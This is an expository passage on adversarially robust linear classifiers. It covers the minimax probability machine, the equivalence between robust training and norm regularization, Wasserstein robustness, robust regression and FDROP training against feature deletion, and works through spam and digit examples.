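The same inequality can describe a whole class instead of a single example. In *Minimax Probability Machine*, the 2001 conference version of their work, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues look for the linear classifier with the highest accuracy α guaranteed in both classes for every distribution with the given class means and covariances.

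Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the class means, σ₊ and σ₋ for the standard deviations of the score in each class, and κ for √(α/(1 − α)). By the derivation above, the mean score of the positive class must be at least κσ₊ above zero and that of the negative class at least κσ₋ below it. Adding the two conditions removes the bias:

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) ≥ κ(σ₊ + σ₋)

The largest possible κ is thus the distance between the mean scores divided by the sum of the standard deviations. Multiplying w by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so w·(μ₊ − μ₋) can be fixed at 1. What remains is a small second-order cone program:

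minimize over w: √(wᵀΣ₊w) + √(wᵀΣ₋w) subject to w·(μ₊ − μ₋) = 1

The worst-case error is 1/(1 + κ²). If the mean scores are 6 apart and both standard deviations are 1, then κ is 3 and neither class's error rate can exceed 10 percent. If the standard deviations are 2 and 1, κ falls to 2 and the bound rises to 20 percent, with the boundary twice as far from the mean of the more variable class. Assuming normal distributions gives the same classifier but a much lower predicted error, about 0.13 percent for κ = 3.

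The optimization problem has only two cone terms, regardless of the number of training examples. Lanckriet and colleagues give the solver's complexity as O(n³) for n features, or O(ln³) when it includes estimating the means and covariances from l examples. Their own implementation alternates between updating the two standard deviations and solving a weighted least-squares problem, and converges to the global optimum.

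They tested the method on five datasets, averaging over 50 random splits into 90 percent training and 10 percent test data. The table gives their results for linear classifiers. The third column, added here, converts each guarantee into the approximate accuracy that the same κ would imply if the scores were normally distributed.

| Dataset | Guaranteed accuracy α | Accuracy implied by normal scores | Test accuracy |
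|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2% | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 75.0% | 73.8% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 90.1% | 75.1% |

The guarantee held on average in every dataset, but it was loose. For Pima, the guaranteed accuracy was below 50 percent. The method was more accurate than a linear support vector machine on breast cancer (97.2 versus 92.6 percent) and Pima (73.8 versus 70.1), but less accurate on Ionosphere (85.4 versus 87.8).

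The method gives both classes the same worst-case accuracy. This suits few spam filters, because losing a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting spam through. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) credits Huang and colleagues with a version that allows unequal accuracies. A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only distributions with the stated means and covariances. If a spammer rewords every message after training, the mean of the spam class shifts and the bound no longer applies. An ellipsoid around each message does cover rewording, as long as the reworded message stays inside it.

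### When the covariance is wrong

The probabilities above assume that the true mean and covariance are known, but in practice both are estimated. If the noise in the four-feature example has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the 0.75 set aside for a 90 percent guarantee is only 1.5 standard deviations of the score, and the guaranteed probability drops to 69 percent. Ignoring correlation can also lower the guaranteed probability. If each standard deviation is 0.1 but the four errors always move together, the score's standard deviation is 0.35 instead of 0.25, and the guaranteed probability drops to 82 percent. Overestimating the covariance keeps the guarantee valid but requires more margin than necessary.

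Sonar, a real dataset, may show the effect. It has 60 features and 208 examples, so each class covariance has 1,830 distinct entries, estimated from about 100 examples. Training can favor directions in which the sample happens to vary little, which makes κ too high. This would help explain why test accuracy was 15 points below the forecast that assumes normally distributed scores, although scores that are far from normal could also contribute.

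The 2001 paper left open the consequences of using estimated moments. In the 2002 journal version, Lanckriet and colleagues handled them with a simple change to the input data. If the true covariance matrix differs from the estimate by at most ρ in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), then the variance of the score exceeds its estimate by at most ρ‖w‖². Adding ρ to each diagonal entry of the estimated matrix therefore covers every such error without changing the solver. In the four-feature example, doubling all the standard deviations corresponds to ρ = 0.06. The protected margin at 90 percent is then 1.52, compared with 2.0 if the larger noise had been known exactly.

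More data improve the estimates of the mean and covariance but do not make the bound tight. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that the set of distributions with a given mean and covariance does not shrink to a single distribution as the sample grows, so even with exact moments the classifier guards against distributions that the data rule out. They instead consider all distributions within a chosen distance of the training data, measured by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The chosen distance can be reduced as examples accumulate.

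## When training against bounded noise equals ordinary regularization

Giving each example its own region of possible inputs adds constraints to the training problem and often requires a cone solver. If the adversary instead has one budget shared across the whole training sample, training an ordinary regularized classifier solves the minimax problem. El Ghaoui and Lebret found a similar link between robustness and regularization for least-squares regression in 1997, according to Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues. Xu and colleagues proved the equivalence for the hinge loss in 2009.

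### One budget for the whole sample

Suppose the adversary may change all m training examples, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to no more than c:

‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₘ‖ ≤ c

Write ‖w‖∗ for the dual norm of the weights. The theorem states that if no linear classifier separates the training classes, then for every w and b

max over δ₁, …, δₘ of Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) = c‖w‖∗ + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

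The left side is the worst-case total loss, and the right side is the clean loss plus a penalty on the weights. The two sides are equal for every classifier, so the same classifier minimizes both.

The proof first shows that the adversary can add at most c‖w‖∗ to the total hinge loss, because a change δᵢ lowers the margin of example i by at most ‖δᵢ‖ × ‖w‖∗ and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. It then shows that the adversary can reach this bound by using the whole budget on one misclassified example. The hinge loss of that example is already positive, so every unit of lost margin adds a full unit of loss.

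Non-separability guarantees that every choice of weights misclassifies at least one example. If the data are separable, the equality can fail. Take a single feature, a positive example at 1, a negative example at −1 and a budget of 0.4. With no bias, any weight of at least 1.67 keeps both margins at 1 or more after the worst change, so the worst-case loss is zero. Classifiers with boundaries elsewhere between the two points can also reach zero, so the minimax problem has many solutions. The penalized problem has only one, a weight of 1 and no bias, because the penalty keeps growing with the weight. The first half of the proof does not use non-separability, so the penalized loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

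The theorem also holds for some other ways of sharing the budget. The adversary may be allowed to alter only one example, or spreading changes over several may use up more of the budget. The penalty stays the same because the adversary loses nothing by concentrating on one misclassified example. If an ellipsoid limits the change instead of a norm, the penalty is γ√(wᵀΣw). The set of allowed changes must be symmetric, so that the most a change can raise the score equals the most it can lower it. The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who can add words but not remove them.

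### A norm instead of a squared norm

Doubling the weights doubles the damage that a fixed change can do, which is why the penalty is a norm. A squared norm would quadruple. The standard support vector machine does use a squared norm, ½‖w‖², but Xu and colleagues point out that the two versions are equivalent up to a change in the trade-off constant. Matching the slopes of the two penalties at the solution gives the conversion. If training with the constant C produces nonzero weights w, the same weights solve the norm-penalized problem with

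c = ‖w‖₂ / C

For a weight vector w of length 2.5 and C = 10, the implied budget is 0.25 for the entire sample. The user can compute this budget only after training, because the length of w depends on the data.

Treating c as an amount of noise also suggests ways to set it. Someone who knows the noise distribution can set c to the level that the total noise stays below with, say, 95 percent probability. If they have only a rough belief about the total, they can use its expected value, because the penalized loss is linear in c and averaging over c only replaces c with its mean.

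### A separate budget for every example

Now let the adversary change each example by up to ε, regardless of what happens to the others. The worst-case total loss is

Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖∗)

The penalty is now inside each hinge. It adds its full amount to the loss of an example with a clean margin of 1 or less, and adds nothing if the margin is at least 1 + ε‖w‖∗.

The four-feature weights (2, 1, 1, −0.5) have length 2.5, so an L2 budget of 0.4 gives a penalty of 1.0. The table applies both kinds of budget to four examples with different clean margins.

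| Clean margin | Clean hinge loss | Loss with one shared budget of 0.4 | Loss with separate budgets of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

The shared budget adds 1.0 to the total loss once, while separate budgets can add as much as 1.0 for each example. Separate budgets add 2.5 in total here and could add 1,000 in a sample of 1,000. No single value of c reproduces their effect for every classifier, because the added loss depends on how many examples have small margins. A shared budget large enough to cover every combination of separate changes would be 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the total loss would be 5.7, which overstates the loss that separate changes can cause.

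Separate budgets better describe real attackers such as spammers, who act independently. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, model evasion as changing one malicious sample, up to a maximum distance, to make it look as legitimate as possible. A standard support vector machine with an implied shared budget of 0.25 over 1,000 examples allows for an average change of only 0.00025 per message, so its regularization does not guarantee protection against a rewording large enough to help a spammer.

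The shared budget often works better for ordinary noise. Xu and colleagues cite experiments by Trafalis and Gilbert (2007) in which a norm-regularized classifier often outperformed one trained with separate budgets when the noise was neutral.

Training with separate budgets still needs a regularizer, since it can overfit a small sample. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) derives how such classifiers behave in high dimensions for several attacks and regularizing norms. When data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the permitted changes grow.

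### Matching the penalty to the attack

Both versions contain the same dual norm, which gives a practical rule for choosing the penalty. If the attacker can change every feature slightly (an L-infinity attack), the rule is to penalize the L1 norm of the weights. If the attacker changes a few features a lot (an L1 or sparse attack), the rule is to penalize the largest absolute weight. An L2 attack calls for the standard L2 penalty. Demontis and colleagues base this rule on the shared-budget theorem and then apply it to an attacker who has a fresh budget for each message. The same choice of norm still applies in that setting, but regularization is no longer exactly equivalent to training against the noise, and c no longer measures how far a message may change.

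Choosing the wrong norm can leave a model vulnerable when there are many features, since an L-infinity attack on n equal weights does √n times as much damage as an L2 attack of the same size. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) has the same factor in its bound for L-infinity attacks on models that minimize the L2 norm.

The L1 penalty creates a conflict between sparsity and security. It sets some weights to zero, which saves memory and computing time on a phone and makes decisions easier to interpret, but also makes those decisions depend on fewer features. Three classifiers that all give the message (1, 1, 1, 1) a margin of 3.5 illustrate the problem.

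| Weights | L1 norm | Largest weight | Margin after the worst single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| (1.25, 1.25, 1, 0) | 3.5 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| (0.875, 0.875, 0.875, 0.875) | 3.5 | 0.875 | 2.625 |

The L1 penalty is the same for all three classifiers, so if the first feature is even slightly more useful, training puts all the weight on it. This does no harm against an L-infinity attacker, but it leaves the classifier vulnerable to one who deletes a word. A penalty on the largest weight favours the third classifier but gives up sparsity.

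Demontis and colleagues proposed a compromise, the octagonal regularizer:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

Its name comes from the shape of its unit ball in two dimensions. Raising ρ from 0 towards 1 trades sparsity for security, and training remains a linear program. The team compared it with four other penalties on spam, PDF malware and handwritten digits, representing each email by the presence or absence of 200 words. They drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious samples from each dataset, used half for training, and repeated the procedure five times.

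As the attacker changed more words or PDF keywords, the classifier with a penalty on its largest weight lost detection performance most slowly. The octagonal version was reasonably secure with much sparser weights. On the one digit the team showed, a 9 altered to pass as an 8, the two classifiers whose penalties include the largest weight resisted the sparse attack better, while the standard support vector machine and a mixture of L1 and squared L2 penalties resisted the L2 attack better. That agrees with the rule, but a single digit is weak evidence. The team also tuned every classifier with a score that rewarded even weights and sparsity as well as accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

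A method that was not derived from the rule also supports it. In *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Torkamani (2016) trained a model to label the nodes of a graph while an adversary changed the nodes' attributes. Many of the learned weights shared the same maximum value, which led him to suggest that an L-infinity penalty might achieve similar robustness.

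### Structured outputs and distributions

A structural support vector machine predicts a set of related labels together, such as the labels of all the nodes in a graph or the parse tree of a sentence. Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, proved that robust training of these models also reduces to ordinary training with an additional regularizer. For an ellipsoidal uncertainty set, the regularizer comes from the dual norm. For a polyhedral set, it is linear in the weights after a transformation that depends on the polyhedron's faces. A modeler can combine the two kinds of set to limit related changes jointly and still solve a regularized problem.

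In these proofs, the adversary perturbs the feature vector that the model computes from an input and a candidate output, which is not always the same as editing the input. In tests on real data, robust models outperformed non-robust ones when the test distribution had drifted from the training distribution. One such test, in Torkamani's thesis, used training data from 2004 and test data from 2003 to 2013. Drift over several years is a realistic challenge, but it is not designed to defeat the classifier.

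Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtained norm regularization from their set of probability distributions near the training data, with the Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move on average) as the measure of nearness. If the adversary may move inputs by an average of ε but may not change labels, the worst-case expected hinge loss is

(1/m) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + ε‖w‖∗

This result also holds for separable data, because the adversary can split an example and move a small part of its probability a long way. If an example has a clean margin of 3.5, with ‖w‖₂ = 2.5 and ε = 0.4, moving the whole example by 0.4 leaves a margin of 2.5 and no loss. Moving a tenth of its probability by 4 produces a loss of 7.5 on that tenth, or 0.75 on average. Moving a hundredth by 40 gives an average loss of 0.975, and the average approaches ε‖w‖₂ = 1.0 as the fraction shrinks.

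This is an odd model of an attacker, because the worst case relies on a tiny number of enormous changes. If features have natural limits, as pixels do, such changes are impossible and the formula gives only an upper bound. The model is more useful as an account of sampling error. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that this approach and classical robust training agree when the data satisfy a separability condition.

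Later work examined how far the equivalence extends. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) reports that Wasserstein robust optimization is exactly equivalent to a norm penalty for linear models with many common losses. For smooth nonlinear models, the equivalence is only asymptotic, and the penalty depends on the gradient of the loss instead of the norm of the weights. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove one such equivalence for a range of losses and show that it cannot extend to other convex losses with bounded slope.

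### Ridge regression and the lasso

Regression predicts a number instead of a class. Ridge regression adds a squared L2 penalty to the squared error, and the lasso adds an L1 penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues compared both with linear regression trained under a separate budget ε for each example. The worst-case squared error of one example is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)²

Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a squared-norm penalty and a cross term, 2ε|y − w·x|‖w‖∗. The cross term makes the penalty heavier on examples that the model fits badly, so this training is not equivalent to ridge regression or the lasso in general. But if the outputs are positive, each feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough, then training against L2 changes gives the same solution as ridge regression for some penalty, and training against L-infinity changes gives the same solution as the lasso.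 On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables each, the lasso and L-infinity training produced almost indistinguishable weights over a range of penalties and budgets.

The methods differ when there are more features than examples, so that many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. For every noise budget below a threshold, robust training selects the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression and the lasso approach such a fit only as their penalties shrink to zero.

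A single example with output 1 and an input of length 1 shows why. The best weight vector has the form αx, and the worst-case error before squaring is

|1 − α| + ε|α|

If ε is less than 1, raising α to 1 reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty, so the model fits the example exactly. If ε exceeds 1, the best α is 0 and the model ignores the input. A small ε can therefore leave a model that reproduces all the noise in its training outputs, and a small increase in ε may suddenly change the fit. In ridge regression, by contrast, α = 1/(1 + λ), which declines smoothly as the penalty λ grows.

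Robust regression is easier to tune than the lasso, because the right lasso penalty depends on the noise in the outputs, which the user seldom knows. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound comparable to the lasso's for L-infinity training with a budget that depends on the sizes of the inputs and the numbers of features and examples, but not on the noise. On a wheat genetics dataset, L-infinity training with a budget chosen this way performed about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation.

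The square-root lasso, which minimizes the square root of the average squared error plus an L1 penalty, shares this advantage. It is also a robust method, but its budget limits the total change to each feature across all examples. As with the hinge loss, the penalty sits outside the loss when the budget is shared over the sample and inside it when each example has its own budget. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) describes the problem with separate budgets as convex but inefficient to solve, because it lacks the specialized algorithms that make the lasso fast.

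### Robustness as an explanation of generalization

The abstract of the 2009 paper presents robustness as "the reason regularized SVMs generalize well", which is a larger claim than the equivalence. The usual explanation is that regularization limits the gap between training and test error by restricting the classifiers that training can choose from. Xu and colleagues instead treat a test sample as a disturbed copy of the training sample.

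Their argument draws m training examples and m test examples from the same distribution. It pairs each test example, where possible, with a training example that has the same label and lies within a distance c, using no example twice. To show that most examples find a partner, the proof divides the input space into small cells. As m grows, the numbers of training and test examples in each cell become nearly equal relative to m, so the unpaired share, γ, shrinks to zero. Each paired test example is a training example with a change of at most c, which gives

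average test error ≤ γ + c‖w‖₂ + average training hinge loss

Xu and colleagues then let c shrink slowly as the sample grows. For sufficiently rich and smooth kernels, they prove that the classifier's error converges to the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. Statisticians call this property consistency. (The step from changes in the kernel feature space to changes in the input space needs separate scrutiny.)

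The proof establishes consistency, but it is of little use at the sample sizes on which people train support vector machines. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, the construction needs about 565 million cells. The paper's probability bound then gives no information about whether the unpaired share is below 10 percent until the sample exceeds 300 billion examples. Even at that size, weights of length 2.5 would make the penalty term 1.25, putting the bound on the error rate above 1, where it rules nothing out. Support vector machines generalize well from a few hundred examples, so something other than this pairing must explain their success there.

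The proof also replaces only one of four steps in an earlier consistency proof by Steinwart. Since the robust and regularized problems have the same solution, their equivalence alone cannot establish that one description is the cause and the other a by-product.

One example in the paper does support a role for robustness. A kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 for all others lets a support vector machine fit its training data as closely as desired. On new inputs, the classifier always predicts the same class, so it is wrong half the time when the classes are balanced. The norm of its weights is controlled, but even the smallest change to an input moves it to an unrelated point in the kernel feature space. Controlling the norm is therefore not enough for good predictions on new inputs unless the kernel also keeps nearby inputs close together.

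The robust view has a clearer advantage when the test data do not follow the training distribution. If the test set is a copy of the training set altered by at most c in total, the penalized training loss is an upper bound on the test loss, with no assumption about where the examples came from.

The Wasserstein approach has a similar difficulty with dimension under ordinary sampling. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues first obtain a generalization bound by making the set of distributions large enough to contain the true one. The required distance shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/(n+1)) for m samples and n features, so with ten features, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Their improved bound shrinks in proportion to m^(−1/2) whatever the dimension, but it also restricts the set of classifiers, as the usual explanation does. They cite Blanchet and colleagues' result that distances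 shrinking at this rate are asymptotically optimal, even though the resulting sets are too small to reliably contain the true distribution. A well-chosen penalty can therefore work without protecting the classifier against every distribution that might have produced the data.

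## Training against the deletion of a fixed number of features

The harm from a deletion depends on the input as well as the weights, so training against deletions does not reduce to adding a norm to the loss. In FDROP, Globerson and Roweis minimize ½‖w‖² plus C times the total hinge loss after the worst K deletions from each training example.

### From K deletions to one quadratic program

For a single example, let cⱼ = y·wⱼxⱼ be the contribution of feature j to the margin, and let aⱼ be 1 if the adversary deletes feature j and 0 otherwise. The most that K deletions can take from the margin is

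s = max Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ, subject to aⱼ ∈ {0, 1} and Σⱼ aⱼ = K

and the worst-case loss is max(0, 1 − clean margin + s). For known weights, sorting the contributions gives s. During training the weights are unknown, and so is the order of the contributions. In two steps, Globerson and Roweis avoided writing a separate constraint for every possible set of deletions.

The first step is to let each aⱼ take any value from 0 to 1, as if the adversary could delete part of a feature. This doesn't increase the most the adversary can take from the margin. If two features are partly deleted, shifting some of the deletion from the smaller contribution to the larger never lowers the total taken, and the shift can continue until one of the two values reaches 0 or 1. Repeating this removes every fraction, because the values add up to the whole number K and so can't include just one fraction. In the four-feature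 example, the contributions are (2, 1, 1, −0.5). With K = 2, the whole deletions (1, 1, 0, 0) and the partial ones (1, ½, ½, 0) both take 3 from the margin.

The relaxed problem is a linear program for fixed weights, but it still multiplies aⱼ by wⱼ, and training would have to maximize over one while minimizing over the other. The second step replaces it with its dual, which contains no such product:

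s = min Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ, subject to z + vⱼ ≥ cⱼ and vⱼ ≥ 0 for every j

The unknowns are one number z for the example and one number vⱼ for each feature. No permitted z and v can give less than the adversary can achieve, because

Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ ≤ Σⱼ aⱼ(z + vⱼ) = Kz + Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ ≤ Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ

The equality holds because the aⱼ sum to K, and the last inequality holds because no aⱼ exceeds 1. By linear-programming duality, the smallest value of the right side equals the largest value of the left side.

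The number z works as a threshold. For a fixed z, the best vⱼ is the amount by which cⱼ exceeds z, or zero if it does not. The table shows several thresholds for the four-feature example with K = 2.

| z | v | Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 3.5 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 3.5 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 |

The minimum, 3, is the sum of the two largest contributions. In general the best threshold lies between the Kth and the (K+1)th largest contribution, and here both are 1.

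With this minimization in place of the adversary's maximization, the whole training problem is

minimize over w, b, ξ, z, v: ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject, for every example i and feature j, to

- yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + Kzᵢ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ
- zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ
- vᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The labels, the inputs and K are known numbers, so every constraint is linear in the unknowns and the problem is a quadratic program, like the ordinary support vector machine. Making zᵢ and vᵢⱼ larger than necessary only makes the first constraint harder to satisfy, so it cannot lower the objective. The bias b acts as the weight of a constant feature that the adversary cannot delete. For a 784-pixel image with K = 25, one margin constraint, 784 short inequalities and some sign conditions replace about 10⁴⁷ sets of deletions.

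### Exactly K or at most K deletions

Globerson and Roweis describe K as the maximum number of features the adversary can delete, but their formula makes it delete exactly K. In the four-feature example with K = 4, the adversary must therefore delete every feature, which leaves a margin of 0, although it could reach −0.5 by deleting fewer.

The program for exactly K deletions allows zᵢ to be negative, and the minimum for K = 4 is at z = −0.5. Adding the constraint zᵢ ≥ 0 gives the program for at most K deletions, which Teo and colleagues later used. The distinction seldom matters for text or images, because the adversary can use surplus deletions on absent words or black pixels, where they have no effect. It can matter for dense data, such as a short list of medical measurements.

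### Weights built from partly deleted examples

Like the ordinary support vector machine, FDROP has a dual problem with one coefficient αᵢ, between 0 and C, for each training example. In the ordinary machine, the weight of feature j is Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ. In FDROP it is

wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ(1 − λᵢⱼ)

where λᵢⱼ is the deleted share of feature j in example i. Each share lies between 0 and 1, and the shares of one example add up to K. The optimal weights are therefore a combination of training examples that have each lost K features' worth of content. Globerson and Roweis point out that the shares can be fractions, so no feature has to disappear completely.

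A training set with a single example shows where the fractions come from. Suppose the example is x = (2, 1, 1, 1) with label +1, no bias and C = 1. An ordinary support vector machine learns the weights (0.29, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14). The margin is 1, and the first feature contributes 0.57 of it, so deleting that feature leaves 0.43. FDROP with K = 1 learns the weights (0.17, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33). Each feature then contributes 1/3 to the margin, which is 1.33 with no deletions and exactly 1 after any single deletion.

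The deleted shares in this solution are 10/13 for the first feature and 1/13 for each of the others. A share of 1 for the first feature would reduce its weight to zero, and the adversary would then do better to delete one of the other three. In game-theoretic terms, the shares are a mixed strategy in which the adversary deletes a feature at random, choosing the strong first feature 77 percent of the time. Neither the learner nor the adversary can do better by changing only their own choice of weights or deletions.

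The solver has to find the shares along with the coefficients. Globerson and Roweis keep the dual convex by treating each product αᵢλᵢⱼ as a single unknown. The shares also appear in the dot products between examples, so a kernel function cannot simply replace them as it does in the ordinary dual.

### Deleting the same features from every example

FDROP is tractable because the adversary chooses deletions separately for each example, so the worst total loss is the sum of the worst individual losses. The hinge loss never falls when s rises, so maximizing s, which is a linear problem, and then applying the hinge gives each example's worst loss.

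Under uniform deletion, the adversary deletes the same K features from every example and must maximize a sum of hinge losses directly. The two spam messages (1, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 1, 1), with weights (2, 1, 1, −0.5), show why ranking the features no longer works. Deleting either the first two features or the second and third reduces the sum of the two margins by 5. Deleting the first pair leaves both margins at 0.5, for a total loss of 1, while deleting the second pair leaves margins of 1.5 and −0.5, for a total loss of 1.5. The damage depends on how the lost margin is distributed over the examples, which scores for individual features don't capture.

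The training problem is still convex in the weights, but the inner maximization is an obstacle. As before, allowing partial deletions does not change the maximum, but the total hinge loss is a convex function of the deletions. A search for the maximum can therefore stop at a set of deletions that gives a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest loss overall. Linear-programming duality does not apply to such a problem. Globerson and Roweis wrote that it does not seem to be efficiently solvable, which is weaker than a proof of hardness.

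### The adversary's choices and feature selection

The adversary deletes the features that the classifier relies on most, so FDROP ranks features as a by-product. Feature selection, the usual way to rank them, looks for a small set of features that would support an accurate classifier on their own.

Deleting a feature that is informative on its own may do little harm if another feature carries the same information, as when two words always appear together. FDROP also picks features separately for each example, whereas feature selection normally picks one set for the whole dataset. To get a single set from FDROP, Globerson and Roweis suggested counting how often the adversary deletes each feature.

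Feature selection minimizes the loss over both the weights and the choice of features. Different sets of features can reach their lowest loss at different weights, so the minimum over many sets is usually not convex in the weights, and the best solution is hard to find. This remains true when each example may keep its own K best features, even though sorting is enough to find those features for given weights. FDROP instead takes the maximum loss over the same kind of sets, which preserves convexity. Globerson and Roweis therefore hoped that FDROP could serve as a tractable substitute for feature selection. They supported this with only one sentence, which reported that initial evaluations gave results similar to InfoGain, a standard score for how much a single feature reveals about the class.

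### Tests on digits and spam with missing features

Globerson and Roweis compared FDROP with a linear support vector machine in four settings. They trained both on intact data and deleted features only afterwards.

The synthetic task had 20 features and drew its labels from a logistic model with a weight of 5 on the first feature and −2 on each of the other 19. At test time, the first feature was set to zero with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1. The support vector machine's error rose with that probability, while the error of FDROP with K = 1 stayed roughly constant. During training, the FDROP adversary had deleted the first feature in every positive example where that feature was 1. The result confirms that the mechanism works as intended in a setting where K equals the number of fragile features.

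The team tested the classifiers on the 12 pairs of MNIST digits for which a support vector machine had an error rate above 5 percent. It trained each classifier on only 50 images per digit, chose the settings on 200 held-out images and measured the error on another 300, then repeated the procedure with 20 random subsets. The team deleted between 0 and 150 of the 784 pixels, in steps of 25. FDROP's error rose less than the support vector machine's as the number of deleted pixels increased.

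The deletions in these tests were random. The held-out images had as many pixels deleted as the test images, and the team chose K separately for each digit pair and deletion level. The best K grew with the number of deleted pixels but stayed far below it. For the digits 4 and 7 with 50 pixels deleted, the error fell until K reached about 25.

The gap arises because random deletions do much less damage than worst-case ones. Two random deletions from the four-feature message reduce its margin by 1.75 on average, since each feature has an even chance of being deleted, while a single worst-case deletion reduces it by 2. Training with K = 1 therefore prepares the classifier for more than the average damage of two random deletions, and a larger K would sacrifice accuracy to guard against losses that rarely happen by chance.

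The digit results therefore show that worst-case training can help against random failures if K is tuned on data with failures of the same kind. They are weak evidence about protection from an adversary, since a classifier trained with K = 25 has no guarantee against 50 deletions chosen to do harm, even on its own training images. The tuning also weakens one of the original arguments for the method. Globerson and Roweis preferred the worst case to a model of random deletion because nobody can know in advance how features will disappear, but they relied on that knowledge to choose K. Where the threat is random deletion, training for it directly may work better, as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015) found on MNIST in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* when more than 10 percent of the pixels were missing. Dekel and colleagues tested an adversary who deletes the most damaging pixels,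 and found that when every pixel was equally easy to delete, even small deletion budgets ruined all the classifiers they compared on MNIST, including FDROP.

The two spam tests used even smaller training sets of 50 emails each, with 200 emails for tuning and 300 for testing. Spambase, a public collection, has 4,601 emails, of which 39.4 percent are spam, described by 57 terms. The other collection came from the mailbox of one of the two researchers and has 5,000 emails, of which 40 percent are spam, described by 185 terms. The team deleted up to 50 features.

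On Spambase, FDROP made fewer errors than the support vector machine even when no features were deleted. Globerson and Roweis suggested that the emails may have changed over time or that the support vector machine may have overfitted its small sample. Overfitting is plausible because there were about as many training emails as features. If overfitting was the cause, the benefit would come from more even weights rather than from protection against deletion.

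On the private collection, FDROP did better up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both methods approached an error of about 40 percent, the same as a filter that labels every email legitimate. This is easier to explain if the deletions fell mainly on terms that the emails contained, since 20 or more such deletions could leave many messages almost empty, and no choice of weights can help with an empty message. If the deletions were spread evenly over all 185 terms, even 50 of them would leave almost three quarters of the vocabulary in place.

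### The size of the program, and a test on unaltered email

The small training sets in these tests limited the program's size. For m examples and n features, it has roughly m × n variables, most of them the vᵢⱼ, compared with m + n for an ordinary support vector machine. A digit pair with 100 training images needs about 78,400 variables, while an ordinary machine needs 884. Globerson and Roweis considered the program feasible for about 1,000 examples with 1,000 features, or about a million variables.

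That estimate depends on the structure of the constraints. The inequality zᵢ + vᵢⱼ ≥ yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ involves only three unknowns, and even the margin constraint involves only the weights and the variables of one example. A solver that ignores this structure becomes impractical as the problem grows. In a chapter for *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis note that each iteration of an interior-point method needs memory that grows with the square of m × n and time that grows with its cube. For a million variables, a full matrix would have 10¹² entries and take up 8 terabytes.

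Either way, the program isn't practical to solve for larger datasets. Teo and colleagues estimated that MNIST would require about 10 million variables, which they called impractical. They instead used a faster solver that works directly on the weights and finds the worst deletions by sorting.

The 2008 chapter used such a solver for a spam test that was too large for the quadratic program, which would have had about 828 million variables. The 4,000 training emails came from one inbox and the 7,500 test emails from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. The researchers chose K and C on a separate tuning dataset and arrived at K = 14. They deleted nothing from the test emails.

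| Method | Accuracy | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| FDROP, K = 14 | 86.63% | 94.03% |

The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random spam message gets a higher score than a random legitimate one. FDROP removed about 41 percent of the support vector machine's errors. This is better evidence of practical value than the tests with artificial deletions, because the words differed between inboxes for reasons the researchers did not control. But the experiment did not include spammers who react to the filter, and it did not show how much of the gain a simpler way of spreading the weights, such as a penalty on the largest weight, would have achieved.

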